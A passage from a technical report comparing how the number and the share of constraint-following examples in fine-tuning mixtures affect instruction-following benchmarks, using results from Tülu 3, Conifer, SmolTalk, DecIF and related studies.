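|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 939,344 | 3.2% | 72.8 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 31.5 |
| Without persona data | 654,425 | 0% | 53.6 | 13.5 | 76.8 | 30.1 |
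| Without WildChat | 839,344 | 3.6% | 70.1 | 7.5 | 75.8 | 31.8 |
| Without safety data | 828,361 | 3.6% | 71.0 | 12.4 | 76.9 | 32.6 |
| Without mathematics data | 605,092 | 5.0% | 70.6 | 12.0 | 64.1 | 23.5 |

Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points. That data included 29,980 constraint examples, but also about 220,000 mathematics examples and about 35,000 code examples, so the drop was not due to the constraint examples alone. Removing all the mathematics data, including the persona mathematics, lowered the score by only 2.2 points. Unless the persona code had a surprisingly large effect, most of the 19.2-point drop must come from removing the constraint examples.

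Each removal in the last three rows raised the constraint share without changing the constraint data, and the IFEval score fell slightly each time. The falls are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that general data was diluting the constraint data or that a developer could raise adherence by discarding general examples. WildChat may even help, since some of its real prompts contain constraints.

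Even without persona data, the model scored 11.3 points higher on IFEval than Llama 3.1 trained on the Tülu 2 mixture, which scored 42.3. Better general data therefore probably accounts for a good part of the total improvement. The base model also matters. With the same mixture and 3.2 percent share, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 82.1.

SmolTalk's developers first trained on MagPie-Ultra, a set of three-turn conversations generated by a large Llama model, and then on MagPie-Ultra plus their constraint, rewriting and summarization datasets. The IFEval score rose from 35.5 to 48.2. If they used the same amounts as in the final mixture, constraint data made up 5.8 percent of the larger set and only about a fifth of the added data. Rewriting and summarization requests often specify a length or a tone, so they may have contributed to the gain.

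The Olmo 3 experiments compared constraint data with other types of data by adding up to 100,000 examples of one type per run to a base mixture of 100,000 reasoning examples. The persona-based constraint data could therefore have made up as much as half of its mixture.

| Training data | IFEval | AlpacaEval | HumanEval+ | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 35.7 | 19.0 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 52.4 |
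| + persona constraint data | 70.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 74.5 | 64.1 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant (chat) | 48.8 | 38.5 | 28.7 | 74.0 | 58.3 |
| + Aya (multilingual) | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 54.4 |
| + safety data | 40.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 74.2 | 53.8 |
| + SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning tasks) | 53.4 | 26.9 | 39.6 | 82.0 | 66.5 |

Constraint data raised IFEval by 34.7 points, but every other addition raised it too, including SYNTHETIC-2, which added 17.7. About half of the apparent benefit of constraint data could therefore come from making a narrow mixture broader. The other 17 points are a better guide to what constraint data adds to an already broad mixture, and they are close to the 19.2 that Tülu 3 lost. The two experiments used different models and settings, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

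### Scores on chat, reasoning and knowledge

None of these experiments found a clear loss of chat quality from constraint data. With Conifer, Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score rose from 6.86 to 7.08 and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.6 to 12.5, while its answers stayed about the same length. Removing persona data from Tülu 3's mixture raised the win rate from 12.4 to 13.5. On 805 instructions, a difference of 1.1 points is about one standard error, so it's weak evidence that constraint data harmed chat. Removing WildChat lowered the win rate much more, to 7.5, so its real conversations mattered more for chat quality than the 3 percent share of constraint data.

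In an appendix, Sun and colleagues also report the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models:

| Test | ShareGPT | With Conifer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| ARC (science questions) | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.3 | 49.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K | 35.4 | 37.5 |
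| Average | 59.7 | 59.6 |

Within that average, TruthfulQA fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. The TruthfulQA loss may have little to do with constraints. Lambert and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores fell as they trained on larger samples of their mixture, even with its proportions unchanged. Using Conifer also meant more training, which could have had the same effect.

Scores fell further in SmolTalk and Olmo 3. Adding the constraint, rewriting and summarization data to MagPie-Ultra lowered GSM8K from 24.3 to 19.9, and adding constraint data to Olmo 3's base mixture lowered HumanEval+ from 35.4 to 25.0. Dilution probably explains part of Olmo 3's drop, since the multilingual, chat and safety additions also made code a smaller part of the mixture and lowered HumanEval+ by 3.7 to 6.7 points. Constraint data lowered it by 10.4 points, so it may do some further harm to coding, perhaps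 by changing how the model presents its code.

Adding mathematics data easily reversed the loss on GSM8K. The SmolTalk developers tried mixtures of 80 percent the combined data and 20 percent mathematics data. With MetaMathQA as the mathematics data, GSM8K rose from 19.9 to 47.1 and IFEval fell from 48.2 to 45.0. Two other mathematics datasets lowered IFEval by only 1.1 and 1.9 points but helped GSM8K less. If a model's mathematics score drops, adding mathematics data is a better first response than removing constraint data.

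The Tülu 3 results are less informative about mathematics. Lambert and colleagues write that the GSM8K score drops without persona data, but their results show it rising from 76.2 to 76.8. Removing the persona data takes out 220,000 mathematics examples, which should lower the score, and the constraint data, which might raise it. These effects could cancel, so the small net change does not prove that constraint data is harmless to reasoning.

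Constraint data can also raise scores on tests that seem unrelated. In the Olmo 3 experiment, MMLU rose from 52.4 to 64.1. The base mixture consisted only of reasoning examples, which may have left the model poor at giving an answer in the requested form. This explanation is likelier than a gain in academic knowledge, since requests for a certain number of paragraphs or a certain keyword are unlikely to teach that much of it.

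### Why 3 percent and 20 percent can both work

A share says how constraint data compares with the rest of the mixture, but the model learns from actual examples. With $N$ examples in total, a share $s$ and $E$ passes through the data, the model trains on constraint examples

$$E \times s \times N$$

times. For Conifer on Mistral-7B this is $4 \times 0.204 \times 66{,}600$, or about 54,000. For Tülu 3 it is $2 \times 0.032 \times 939{,}344$, or about 60,000. The shares differ by a factor of six, but Tülu 3's mixture is 14 times as large and its training made half as many passes, so the two models trained on constraint examples about equally often. SmolTalk, at 72,000, is not far off.

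Neither share would suit the other mixture. At Tulu 3's share of 3.2 percent, Conifer's mixture of 66,600 examples would have included only about 2,100 constraint conversations. At Conifer's share of 20.4 percent, Tulu 3's mixture of 939,344 examples would have needed about 192,000 constraint examples, more than six times as many as it had. With the total fixed, the extra 162,000 would have displaced more examples than Tulu 3's whole code category contains.

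In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the share alone determines adherence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B on the full Tülu 3 and SmolTalk mixtures, and on samples of about 100,000 examples chosen to keep each mixture's proportions. In the samples, the constraint share stayed at about 3 percent, but the number of constraint examples fell to roughly a tenth of the number in the full mixtures.

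| IFEval | Tülu 3, 100,000 | Tülu 3, full | SmolTalk, 100,000 | SmolTalk, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 49.1 | 60.3 | 47.9 | 56.8 |

With the share held constant, the full mixtures scored 8 to 11 points higher. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra constraint examples from that of the extra general ones, but it does show that the effect of a 3 percent share depends on the size of the mixture.

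The two full mixtures, which have similar numbers of constraint examples, also gave Llama-3.1-8B almost the same IFEval score, although their general data is very different. Djuhera and colleagues found that 95 percent of Tülu 3's examples have a single turn, while 70 percent of SmolTalk's have several. Tülu 3 also contains more mathematics, and SmolTalk more editing and creative writing. The smaller model scored 3.4 points higher with Tülu 3.

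Extra passes over the data can have a similar effect to extra examples. SmolLM2 scored 46.7 on IFEval after one pass through SmolTalk, and the final model, after two passes, scored 57.1. Constraint-focused data made up 3.3 percent of the mix in both cases. GSM8K rose by only 3.8 points, so the second pass helped constraint following more than mathematics.

A low share can also be enough to put constraint examples in almost every batch. Tülu 3's training used batches of 128 examples, so at a share of 3 percent an average batch contained about four constraint examples, and fewer than 2 percent of batches would have had none. At a share of 0.5 percent, about half of the batches would have had none. No published experiment covered here tests whether batches without constraint examples matter.

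The number of constraint examples still doesn't fully predict the gain, which differed even where the numbers were similar. Conifer added 7.4 points to Mistral-7B's IFEval score, and Tülu 3 lost 19.2 without its persona data. The most likely reason is that the Tülu 3 data covers IFEval's own types of constraint, while most of Conifer's constraints concern content. Counting conversations also understates the size of Conifer, which averages three turns per conversation. Its total over four passes is about 164,000 responses.

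Olmo 3 Think used about ten times as many constraint examples as the other recipes. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 on IFEval but only 30.0 on IFBench, whose constraint types are new to the model. The larger version had nearly the same share of constraint data and scored 83.7 and 37.0. Even with a large share of carefully checked constraint data, both models did much worse on unfamiliar constraints than on familiar ones. This is a reason to add new types of constraint before adding more examples of the old ones.

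Filtering can unintentionally change the share of constraint data. Djuhera and colleagues combined the two 100,000-example samples and kept only the conversations that a language model had rated highly, which left about 80,000. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 64.4 on IFEval, slightly below its score with either sample alone. They suspected that the filter had removed useful instruction-following examples, so they restored 3,000 conversations from the depleted categories. SmolLM2-1.7B then improved from 49.2 to 52.5, but Llama-3.1-8B fell to 63.9. The evidence for their explanation is mixed, but recounting the constraint data after every filter takes little effort.

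For a new mixture, it makes sense to choose the number of constraint examples first and then calculate their share. Conifer, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk suggest a starting range of 54,000 to 72,000, counting repeats over all passes. With two passes, that means 27,000 to 36,000 distinct examples, which is 9 to 12 percent of a mixture of 300,000 and about 3 percent of a mixture of a million. In a mixture of 60,000 it would be at least 45 percent, leaving little room for anything else, so a developer working at that scale would have to use more passes, as Sun and colleagues did, or accept fewer constraint examples. The range only describes what three teams used, and none of them tested whether a smaller number would have been enough.

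## How many constraint examples are enough

Conifer, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk use similar numbers of constraint examples, but none of their developers tried a third as many or three times as many. *DecIF* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on generated sets of 10,000 to 90,000 constraint examples. It used no general data, so the constraint share stayed at 100 percent as the number of examples changed.

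DecIF generates its data using only a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the main experiments. The model lists broad domains such as sports, then short requests within each domain ("write sports news"), then specific situations in which someone might make each request. It combines a situation with one to five constraints from a fixed list of 30 types, most of them taken from IFEval, and rewrites any instruction whose requirements conflict. Finally, it writes a response, breaks the instruction into yes-or-no questions, and discards the response if any answer is no.

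As the sets grew, scores rose at first and then levelled off or fell on IFEval, Multi-IF and the instruction-following tasks of LiveBench, a broad benchmark with automatic scoring. FollowBench scores kept rising up to 90,000 examples. Hui and colleagues judged 30,000 the best balance and noted that Tülu 3's constraint set is the same size.

They give full results for 10,000 and 30,000 examples on two base models:

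| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 | Qwen-3-8B, 10,000 | Qwen-3-8B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 70.98 | 71.72 | 76.89 | 78.00 |
| IFEval, prompt-level loose | 73.75 | 74.86 | 78.56 | 79.48 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 64.75 | 69.57 | 80.76 | 80.98 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 47.46 | 51.27 | 64.59 | 66.14 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 35.98 | 38.21 | 52.98 | 53.16 |
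| FollowBench, hard rate | 48.29 | 49.25 | 64.84 | 67.83 |
| FollowBench, soft rate | 62.28 | 64.40 | 76.95 | 77.57 |
| LiveBench | 50.50 | 54.30 | 55.00 | 53.70 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, tripling the data raised the strict IFEval score by 0.74 points, or four more prompts out of 541. That gain is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 1.9 points. Changing only the training seed can also move the score this much. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026) reports spreads of 0.7 to 1.5 points on the same metric across three seeds. So there is no evidence here that the extra 20,000 examples helped on IFEval.

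Adding constraint examples beyond the first 10,000 raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score on Multi-IF by 4.8 points. Because the test has 4,501 conversations, that gain is far larger than the choice of prompts could explain. Qwen-3-8B gained only 0.2 points, but it started from a much higher score. A developer who tracked only IFEval would have stopped at 10,000 examples with both models, which would have been too early for Llama-3.1-8B.

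### Why the scores level off

Hui and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that larger sets make the model overfit when scoring uses rule-based metrics, while scores on FollowBench, where GPT-4o judges more subjective requirements, keep improving with a greater variety of scenarios. The claim about variety is plausible, but the claim about overfitting has two problems.

The training data and IFEval largely share their constraint types, so a model that specialised too much in those types should do well on IFEval and badly on new ones. The full Tülu 3 SFT model shows this pattern, scoring 72.8 on IFEval and 20.7 on IFBench, according to Pyatkin and colleagues. But overspecialisation can't explain a fall on IFEval itself, and the DecIF experiments don't include IFBench.

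The other problem is that overfitting usually means memorising a small training set. If the scaling runs used the three passes that Hui and colleagues give for their constraint training, the model saw each example three times whatever the size of the set, and memorising should get harder as the set grows. But the number of updates grows ninefold between 10,000 and 90,000 examples, so the model can drift further from its starting point. Training on 30,000 examples for nine passes would take as many updates as training on 90,000 for three. Drift would be the better explanation if performance fell by the same amount in both runs, and repetition would be if it fell only in the nine-pass run.

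A simpler explanation for the plateau is that the model runs out of new things to learn about these constraints. DecIF prompts contain 2.6 constraints on average before filtering. Spread evenly over 30 types, that is about 870 examples of each type in a set of 10,000 and 7,800 in a set of 90,000. The model probably learns very little from the 5,000th request to avoid commas. However, the situations still vary from example to example, and FollowBench tests how models handle situations and style as well as format.

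Different data should raise the score past a plateau of this kind, and *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. It describes an automated system that repeatedly trains a model, diagnoses its errors and prepares new data. In a 100-hour run on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, persona-based instructions and better selection of responses raised strict IFEval from 66.7 to 74.5. Adding another source of general instruction data raised it only to 74.7. The score then rose to 85.2 when the system added examples that included reasoning about the constraints and a check of the answer against them. A further round focused on precision constraints lowered it to 83.0. This is a single run with several changes along the way, but it agrees with Conifer, where most of the improvement came from examples that included explanations of how the constraints were met.

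### Cleaning and selecting examples

Discarding responses that break a requirement can help more than tripling the amount of data. Hui and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without this step. The IFEval figures below are averages of all four of its scores, and the FollowBench figures are averages of the hard and soft rates.

| DecIF data | IFEval | Multi-IF | FollowBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
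| 10,000, unfiltered responses | 72.1 | 48.7 | 53.7 | 49.9 |
| 10,000, filtered | 75.8 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 50.5 |
| 30,000, unfiltered responses | 73.9 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| 30,000, filtered | 76.9 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 54.3 |

On IFEval, 10,000 filtered examples beat 30,000 unfiltered ones by 1.9 points, but the larger unfiltered set did better on Multi-IF and LiveBench. Omitting the check for conflicting constraints lowered IFEval scores even more than omitting the response filter, to 71.3 with 10,000 examples and 73.4 with 30,000. Hui and colleagues concede that the response filter discards hard instructions more often than easy ones, because models fail them more often. As a filtered set grows, it may mostly gain easy examples.

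The model that generates the data matters too. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 examples from Qwen-3-32B instead of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct raised its hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench from 49.3 to 61.0, but slightly lowered its strict IFEval score, to 69.9. Tripling the original data had changed the FollowBench rate by about one point. If a model's FollowBench score has stalled, a different generator is worth trying before a larger set.

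General methods for selecting a small, good subset of the data have not worked as well for constraints. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compares five such methods, each of which kept 10 percent of a general instruction dataset, using two base models and two datasets. Training on the full dataset gave the highest IFEval score in all four combinations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.8 when trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4 and between 34.1 and 42.4 when trained on the subsets. The gap was smaller for Mistral-7B with WizardLM (50.9 against 47.8 to 48.5). However, the subsets often gave better results than the full data on other tests. With Llama-3.1-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, the study's own method raised the GSM8K score from 47.5 to 55.2.

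*Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern. Training on the full data gave a prompt-level IFEval score of 29.9, compared with 26.1 to 26.4 for 10 percent subsets and 26.1 to 29.4 for 20 percent subsets. None of these gaps would be convincing alone, but all six subsets scored below the full data on IFEval, even though each beat it on average across the benchmarks.

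*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* concludes that instruction following depends more on the amount and coverage of data than on its quality. This doesn't necessarily contradict the DecIF result, because the two works define quality differently. DecIF's filter checks whether a response meets its constraints. The selection methods score general examples on criteria such as difficulty or usefulness as a demonstration, and an ordinary request with a word limit may score low on all of them. To support the conclusion about amount, the IFEval comparison would also need a random 10 percent subset as a control. Without it, the loss could come from having less data, fewer training updates, or the particular examples removed.

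The safest way to prepare a mixture is to remove the constraint data before running a general selection method, filter it separately for broken constraints, and then add it back.

### Training on constraint data alone

The DecIF experiments also include a case that the published recipes lack, which is training on constraint examples alone. Hui and colleagues trained the same two base models on several other datasets, including Tülu 3's 30,000 constraint examples without the rest of its mixture. The table also includes UltraIF, another team's set of 181,000 instructions with constraints. IFEval scores are prompt-level loose accuracy, and FollowBench scores are hard satisfaction rates.

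| Training data | Examples | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | FollowBench, Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, Qwen-3-8B | FollowBench, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (general) | 10,000 | 42.7 | 40.5 | 52.9 | 51.0 |
| Conifer | 13,000 | 49.0 | 45.8 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| DecIF | 10,000 | 73.8 | 48.3 | 78.6 | 64.8 |
| DecIF | 30,000 | 74.9 | 49.3 | 79.5 | 67.8 |
| Tülu 3 constraint set | 30,000 | 72.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 | 69.0 |
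| UltraIF | 181,000 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 71.5 | 62.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.27 on IFEval when fine-tuned on Tülu 3's constraint set alone and 72.8 when fine-tuned on the full Tülu 3 mixture, of which that set makes up 3.2 percent. The difference is about three prompts. Both scores are prompt-level loose accuracy; using the constraint set's strict score of 68.58 instead would exaggerate the gap. Djuhera and colleagues got 74.1 when they retrained on the full mixture, which is still less than two points above the constraint set alone.

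Adding about 909,000 general examples cut the constraint share from 100 percent to 3.2 percent but made almost no difference to the IFEval score. Removing the constraint examples did make a large difference, as the Tülu 3 mixture scored 53.6 without its persona data. The comparison is imperfect because Hui and colleagues used three training passes rather than Lambert and colleagues' two, a higher learning rate and different evaluation software. But if the constraint share had a large effect, these differences would have to be hiding it by coincidence.

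General data still matters for skills other than following constraints. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.4 on GSM8K when trained on 10,000 DecIF examples alone, and 76.2 when trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture.

When datasets differ, the number of examples is a poor predictor of benchmark scores. UltraIF has 18 times as many examples as the smaller DecIF set, but both models scored lower on IFEval when trained on UltraIF. Conifer is slightly larger than that DecIF set, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 25 points lower on IFEval when trained on Conifer. Most of that gap probably comes from DecIF's use of IFEval's constraint types. On FollowBench, which has no such overlap with DecIF's list, the gap was only 2.5 points.

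On Multi-IF, Qwen-3-8B trained on Conifer scored higher than when trained on ShareGPT on the first turn (64.2 to 55.4), but lower on the second (22.6 to 39.6) and third (17.3 to 31.8). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Other synthetic instruction sets didn't produce a drop this large, so constraint data in general is not the cause. The most likely explanation, which nobody has tested, is that each message in Conifer's easy-to-hard conversations is a complete new instruction. A model could learn from them to answer the latest message and disregard earlier ones, whose rules still apply in Multi-IF.

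The form of the DecIF data also affected scores on later turns. When Hui and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on responses with long written-out reasoning, the first-turn score rose from 80.9 to 81.9, but the third-turn score fell from 55.3 to 49.7. They suspect the drop occurred because the training examples were single-turn. A larger constraint set in the wrong format could make this worse, so a developer whose users hold long conversations should test performance on later turns before adding examples.

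The answer also depends on the base model. The same 30,000 Tülu 3 examples produced a loose IFEval score of 64.0 with Gemma-3-4B and 81.5 with Qwen-3-14B. A model that has already had instruction training may not benefit at all. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes notes by an AI agent that had to choose up to 5,000 examples from a pool of Tülu 3 data to improve Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on IFEval. After 15 rounds, its best result only matched the original score of 47.3, using eight examples and a single update. The agent blamed overly aggressive training settings, which is plausible, but it is unclear what gentler settings would have done.

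The range suggested earlier, 54,000 to 72,000 constraint examples counted over all passes, now looks like more than IFEval needs. The smaller DecIF set, which has 30,000 counted the same way, did as well as Tülu 3's data. About 3,000 may be too few, because Llama-3.1-8B scored eight points lower with the 100,000-example sample of Tülu 3, which has about that many constraint examples, than with the full mixture. Ten thousand carefully checked examples covering many constraint types is therefore a reasonable first trial, with 30,000 as the next step if scores on Multi-IF or a held-out constraint test are still improving.

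DecIF data also works inside a mixture. Hui and colleagues replaced the constraint examples in the Tülu 3 mixture with DecIF data and trained Qwen-3-8B on the result. IFEval scores improved, and performance in other domains stayed stable. A replacement like this doesn't show what share of the mixture should be constraint examples.

### Share or count

The small difference between 72.3 and 72.8 suggests that the number of constraint examples matters and their share doesn't. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea directly, but with other skills, in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They trained LLaMA models on varying amounts of mathematics, code and ShareGPT conversations.

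When each skill was trained separately, the amount of data needed varied widely. On the 7-billion-parameter model, going from 336 to 1,344 conversations raised the MT-Bench chat score from 4.0 to 5.1, but going from 21,515 to 86,060 raised it only from 5.85 to 5.88. Mathematics kept improving, with GSM8K rising from 43.4 to 49.1 between 27,535 and 110,142 examples. In the DecIF experiments, IFEval scores level off, more like chat than mathematics, though they need more examples to reach that point.

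Dong and colleagues then held one kind of data constant and varied the other. Four of their runs on the 7-billion-parameter model separate share from count:

| Chat examples | Mathematics and code examples | Chat share | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86,060 | 508 | 99.4% | 5.82 | 16.5 |
| 86,060 | 130,164 | 39.8% | 5.76 | 47.5 |
| 1,344 | 508 | 72.6% | 5.12 | 18.3 |
| 1,344 | 130,164 | 1.0% | 5.09 | 47.7 |

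With 1,344 conversations in the training data, the MT-Bench score was about 5.1 whether chat made up 73 percent of the mixture or 1 percent. With 86,060 conversations, it stayed at about 5.8 as the proportion of chat changed. GSM8K scores likewise depended on the amount of mathematics data and hardly changed with the amount of chat. Dong and colleagues concluded that performance depends on how much of each kind of data is used, and that the ratio between them has little effect.

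They reported an exception for code, where they saw noticeable fluctuations as the ratio changed, and attributed these to the code already in ShareGPT. But in the runs that kept all the code and mathematics data, HumanEval ranged only from 14.6 to 16.5, a difference of three problems out of 164, which is too small to need an explanation. The benchmark was also insensitive to the amount of code data, since 1,251 and 5,005 code examples gave almost the same score in another comparison.

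They argue that the ratio between two kinds of data matters little when the kinds are very different, as chat and mathematics are, but may matter more when they overlap. Constraint data overlaps heavily with chat. A request for a poem and a request for a poem in exactly four lines call for similar responses, so a large amount of one kind could affect the other. None of these experiments included constraint data or measured adherence to constraints. The total amount of data also varied, so larger mixtures got more training.

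Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a formula that shows how share and count are related. They estimate the loss on domain $i$ as

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i (N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of training tokens from the domain and $N$ is the total. The term $k_i (N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ converts the other data into an equivalent amount of domain data, and $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove. The remaining letters are constants fitted to small training runs. If other data transfers poorly, the loss depends almost entirely on $N_i$, and the share $s$ matters only because $N_i = sN$.

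Li and colleagues' fit for general instruction data on Llama-3.2-3B matches this description. In that fit, about 1.3 million tokens of mathematics and code count as roughly 340 tokens of instruction data, and tripling the instruction data would cut the removable part of the loss by about 5 percent. The transfer estimate is weak, however, because the fitting runs for each domain kept the amount of other data constant. They also found that the best proportions change with the total budget, quickly at first and then more slowly.

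### The fixed-total sweeps that exist

The closest thing to a test that varies the amount of constraint data while keeping the total fixed comes from translation. In *Bridging the Terminology Gap*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to use a company's own vocabulary. In food delivery, for example, the Chinese word for "infantry" refers to couriers on foot. Every training mix had 240,000 examples, 20 percent of them general instructions. The other 192,000 were translations, and the number containing specialist terms ranged from none to all of them.

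Terminology accuracy, the rate at which the model used the right term, rose substantially over the sweep, while general translation quality stayed stable. That stability is not very surprising, since translating a sentence with a specialist term is still practice in translation. Because the total number of examples was held constant, the share and count of constraint examples rose together, so the sweep can't show which of them raised the accuracy.

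A companion experiment better separates the effect of the number of terminology examples from the effect of their share of the data. Wei and colleagues kept 20,000 terminology examples and increased the number of general translations to as many as 200,000. Terminology accuracy improved until there were about 140,000 general translations, when terminology examples made up only 12.5 percent of the two kinds combined, and then levelled off. Adding general translations had helped, perhaps because the model became better at translation overall.

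Their full-scale runs showed the same pattern. With terminology examples held at 229,718, increasing the general translations from 1.4 million to 2.2 million raised terminology accuracy from 87.1 to 92.9, while terminology examples fell from 14.1 to 9.5 percent of the two combined. A language model proposed the mixture for each run, but it was instructed to keep terminology data near the maximum and to expect general data to help, so its choice of such a mixture is not independent evidence. The first two increases, of 200,000 general examples each, added 0.8 and 0.4 points, while the last, of 400,000, added 4.7. That larger gain is hard to reconcile with a plateau and may partly be chance.

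Using one fixed translation for each term is a very narrow constraint, and arguably not a constraint in the usual sense. The training was meant to make the model remember the company's terms, so that no one would need to list them in the prompt. The model learned those terms but did not get better at following terms supplied by a user. When Wei and colleagues tested it with custom terms in the prompt, it scored 55.2, compared with 56.2 for the original model.

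Literature searches have found no study that varies the share of constraint data while holding the total amount of training data fixed, at least for ordinary constraint data, which mixes length, format, keyword and content requirements. Li and colleagues use fixed budgets, but their instruction data is general and they measure loss. *LIFT* (2026) compares constraint datasets of controlled size under reinforcement learning, but it varies the kind of constraint rather than the amount of general data.

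Four SFT mixtures would be enough for a first test of share against count:

| Mixture | Constraint examples | General examples | Constraint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| B | 30,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| C | 10,000 | 290,000 | 3.3% |
| D | 30,000 | 270,000 | 10% |

If the number of constraint examples determines adherence, A should match C and B should match D. If their share of the mixture does, A should match D, and C should do worst. The larger mixtures take more updates at the same number of passes, so a fifth run should train on A for three times as many passes as the others, to show how much of any difference comes from longer training. IFEval alone would be a poor test, because DecIF had nearly reached its ceiling there with 10,000 examples. The evaluation should include constraints that leave the model room to improve, such as the later turns of Multi-IF or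 types that the training data doesn't cover.

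## Keeping chat quality and reasoning while adding constraint data

Adding constraint data to the first fine-tuning of a base model has rarely harmed chat quality or reasoning much. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval win rate, for instance, was only 1.1 points higher without its persona data. Larger losses do happen, and the remedy depends on the cause. The constraint data may have displaced general data from a fixed-size training set, its responses may be poor, or the training may have overwritten abilities of an already tuned model.

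| Cause | Usual sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced general data | The loss is largest in skills whose data shrank | Train on the reduced general data without the extra constraint examples; the loss remains |
| Poor responses | Answers become thin or vague, even to prompts without constraints | Keep the prompts and improve the responses; the loss shrinks |
| Forgetting | The model scores below its own starting checkpoint, even in skills unrelated to the new data | Train for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate; the loss shrinks |

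Before retraining a model, it's worth checking whether it has really lost the ability. The automated system in *ImproveAnyTask* samples up to eight responses to a question that the model failed. If some are correct, the model can still do the task, and the problem may be the prompt format or the answer parsing. A wrong diagnosis can make the model worse. In one run, the system detected that 4 percent of outputs were cut off and trained the model to write shorter responses, which lowered its accuracy.

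### Displaced general data

Displacement only happens when the total amount of data is fixed, and its size can be estimated from how fast a skill improves with more data. When Dong and colleagues quadrupled the mathematics data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GSM8K rose by 5.7 points, or about 2.9 points per doubling. If general examples leave the mixture at random, raising the constraint share from $s_0$ to $s_1$ should therefore cost about

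$$2.9 \times \log_2 \frac{1 - s_0}{1 - s_1}$$

points on GSM8K. Going from 10 to 20 percent would cost about 0.5 points, and going from 0 to 40 percent about 2.1. The rate comes from one old model, so these are rough figures. Still, if GSM8K falls by five points at a 20 percent share, displacement is probably not the main reason.

The loss becomes severe when a model is trained on only one kind of data. In the same experiments, a model trained only on mathematics scored 2.53 on MT-Bench, while one trained only on chat scored 5.88. On GSM8K, the chat model scored 11.1 and the mathematics model 49.1. Training only on constraint data is less extreme, because the data contains ordinary requests, but the DecIF models trained this way also scored well below Tülu 3 on GSM8K.

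If some data has to be cut, redundant general examples are the obvious candidates. But the small subsets in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* lowered IFEval scores, so heavy cuts to general data could cancel part of the constraint data's benefit.

Chat and reasoning scores can still fall somewhat even when all the general data stays. Dong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on their full mathematics, code and chat datasets together. It scored 47.5 on GSM8K, compared with 49.1 for a model trained only on the mathematics data, and 5.76 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.88 for one trained only on the chat data. They suspected that the code and mathematics conversations in ShareGPT, the chat dataset, clashed with the dedicated datasets, which answer similar questions in different formats. Removing those conversations, which cut ShareGPT from 86,000 examples to 63,000, reduced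 the conflict.

Constraint data could clash with general data in a similar way if some ordinary chat prompts contain constraints that the recorded answers break. Developers usually filter such examples out of their constraint data, and the same checks would catch many of them in the general data.

### Poor responses in the constraint data

Qi and colleagues tested whether constraints make a model write worse answers. They took 100 instructions from IFEval and FollowBench, each with and without constraints. They deleted the constraints from 50 IFEval prompts by hand, and for FollowBench they paired the original instruction with its level 5 version. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered both versions, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on engagingness, understandability, fluency and coherence.

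The answers written under constraints earned full marks significantly less often. One of them contained vague placeholders such as "[database name]" and gave too little detail. A model fine-tuned on many such responses would presumably learn to write answers that lack detail.

Meeting the constraints may account for part of the gap. Prose without commas is hard to make fluent, so even a good answer to a prompt that forbids them can lose marks. The ratings don't distinguish this unavoidable loss of fluency from careless writing.

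Mathematics problems avoid the difficulty because the final answer is either right or wrong. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 problems with one to three constraints that code can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, 21 reached the correct answer less often with the constraints than without them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 68.8 percent, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's fell from 71.2 to 54.1 percent.

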